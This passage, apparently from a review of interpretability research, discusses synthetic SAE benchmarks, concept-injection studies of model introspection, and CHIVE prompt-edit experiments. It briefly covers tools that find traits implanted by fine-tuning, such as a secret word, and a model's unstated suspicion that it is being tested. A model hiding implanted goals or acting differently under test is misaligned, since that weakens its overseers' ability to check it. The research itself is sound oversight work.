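Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer a different reason to trust a testbed. Their synthetic data reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models. Four were described earlier: the contrasting strengths of Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs (counted as two), the advantage of labelled probes, and the near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The fifth is that letting more latents fire catches more occurrences of a feature but causes more false alarms.

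Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to real models. The benchmark's agreement with five known patterns is encouraging, because a benchmark that contradicted all five would be hard to defend. But reproducing known patterns is a weaker test than predicting something nobody has measured.

The main ranking also generally held when features in the synthetic data were made more or less correlated, common or hierarchical, so the match is unlikely to have come from one lucky setting. But this doesn't show which setting resembles a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features real models have or how strongly these are correlated, and they warn of "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to simulate.

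The comparison also depends on how researchers measured feature quality in real models. Much of that evidence comes from SAEBench, and Chanin found some of its metrics unreliable. A testbed that ranks SAEs the same way SAEBench does may therefore still not show which SAEs recover a model's features.

One new result was how matching pursuit SAEs exploit the overlap between features. Nobody can repeat this experiment directly on a language model, because it requires known features and control over their overlap. A more practical test would be to use the benchmark to predict which of two untried SAE designs will work better, publish the prediction, and then compare the designs on a language-model task that doesn't rely on the same doubtful metrics. Several correct predictions would be much better evidence that benchmark results transfer to language models than a longer list of familiar patterns.

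### Injecting a known concept

Researchers can also create a small piece of ground truth inside a large model without retraining it. In concept injection, an experimenter records a model's activations on text that contains a concept, subtracts its activations on a control text, and adds the resulting vector v to the model's activations in a new conversation:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activation and α sets the strength. The experimenter knows which concept went in, where and how strongly, and can ask the model whether it notices anything.

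In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine Anthropic models could detect and name a concept injected as a vector. The most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did so about 20% of the time when the layer and strength were right. In one example, the vector represented text in capital letters. The model reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have given the concept away, and connected it with loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense". Lindsey points out that only the detection and the concept can be checked, and that the model may have made up the rest.

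Like Atkinson and colleagues, Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and has the right cause, but adds two conditions. The model must not have inferred its internal state from its own output, and the report must come from an internal representation of that state. Lindsey's experiments don't show this last condition directly. Without it, a model could pass by accident. If the model begins its answer with "I am thinking about" and the injected vector makes the word "love" more likely, it will name the right concept without detecting the injection. Lindsey therefore first asks the model whether it detects an injected thought, since making "love" more likely shouldn't by itself produce a "yes".

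However, a "yes" can have other causes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, injection also pushed the model towards "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The paper notes that much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4, may not have this problem.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more general objection. In Lindsey's trials, the model's internal state is unusual exactly when there has been an injection, so a model that detects only that something is odd will answer correctly. Singh and colleagues added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly editing its activations. Four open-weight models often mistook these trials for injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models, whose activations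 are not available outside Anthropic.

It is less clear whether models can identify which concept was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores detection and naming separately, so a model that reports a thought about the wrong concept gets credit only for detection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also separates them, and argues that open models detect a disturbance without identifying its content.

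But Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that the responses of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could contain some information about which concept they had injected. The model normally denied any injection, although the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The responses then contained 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine equally common concepts.

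Concept injection can check whether a model's report depends on a change the experimenter made, but it can't check reports about states that arise naturally or explain why the model made a decision. The experimenter also partly assumes which concept was injected, because the injected vector is a difference between two sets of activations and may not match how the model normally represents that concept.

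Earlier researchers tried to test reports about natural states by sorting sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then asking the model to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the model, so a correct prediction was not evidence that the model had used its internal state.

### Predicting experiments on natural behaviour

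Researchers can sometimes test what causes a natural behaviour by changing the prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this with a program called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviours. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

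In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short piece of code that called a function with the values 10 and 2. The function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The names of the function's inputs caused the mistake. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

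Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads activations, such as an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

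None of the three tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied. Replacing the predictor with models from OpenAI and Google didn't help, and neither did a night of automated tuning. The tools did affect the predictions, but their useful and misleading effects cancelled out. They usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't connect the two. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

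Similar tools have helped investigators find traits that trainers implanted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues explain that an implanted trait often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so there is no out-of-place concept to find.

These experiments provide reliable ground truth about what the model does, because the experimenters ran every edit. They don't provide a way to check claims about the circuit that produces the behaviour, or to test causes that nobody can cleanly remove from a prompt, such as an unstated suspicion that the conversation is a test. The results also don't apply to tools that intervene on the model, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because an intervention could come close to running the experiment itself.

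Karvonen and colleagues regard the failure as a bad sign for harder cases, which is another version of the easy-case argument. But their test may be harder for the tools in one respect, because the predictor can already read the prompt that contains the cause, and a tool has to add information about how the model uses it. If a model suspects a test but never says so, merely detecting that suspicion would provide new information. The result is therefore strong evidence against using these tools to explain how a prompt affects an answer, but weaker evidence against using them to look for hidden thoughts.

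### Whether realism would settle the question

Some researchers see all this as a reason to build better organisms. If an organism were realistic enough, they argue, a method that found its known internals would deserve trust on other models. InterpBench was an early attempt to build such organisms. Others agree that such tests are valuable but argue that builders who train a model realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they intended, while forcing it to learn that algorithm may make the training or the algorithm itself unrealistic. On this view, a high benchmark score can't replace careful checks of each result.

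The dilemma is most serious for mechanisms. A builder can implant a preference by any method and then measure how often the model shows it, as Szablewski and colleagues did, but no similar measurement of behaviour would confirm that a network adds numbers by carrying digits.

For traits, it is hard to know when an organism is realistic enough. Wang and colleagues compare organisms with the model they came from, but an organism could match that model in every other respect and still store its trait differently from a model that acquired the trait over a long training run. Wang and colleagues also warn that builders could over-optimise for these measures, producing organisms that score well without being more realistic.

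Natural behaviours with tested causes could provide an independent standard for judging recipes. A builder could run the same methods on those behaviours and on organisms from each recipe, then keep the recipes whose organisms give the same ranking of methods as the natural behaviours. The CHIVE results can't be used this way yet because none of the three tools beat the baseline on natural behaviour, so there is no ranking to match.
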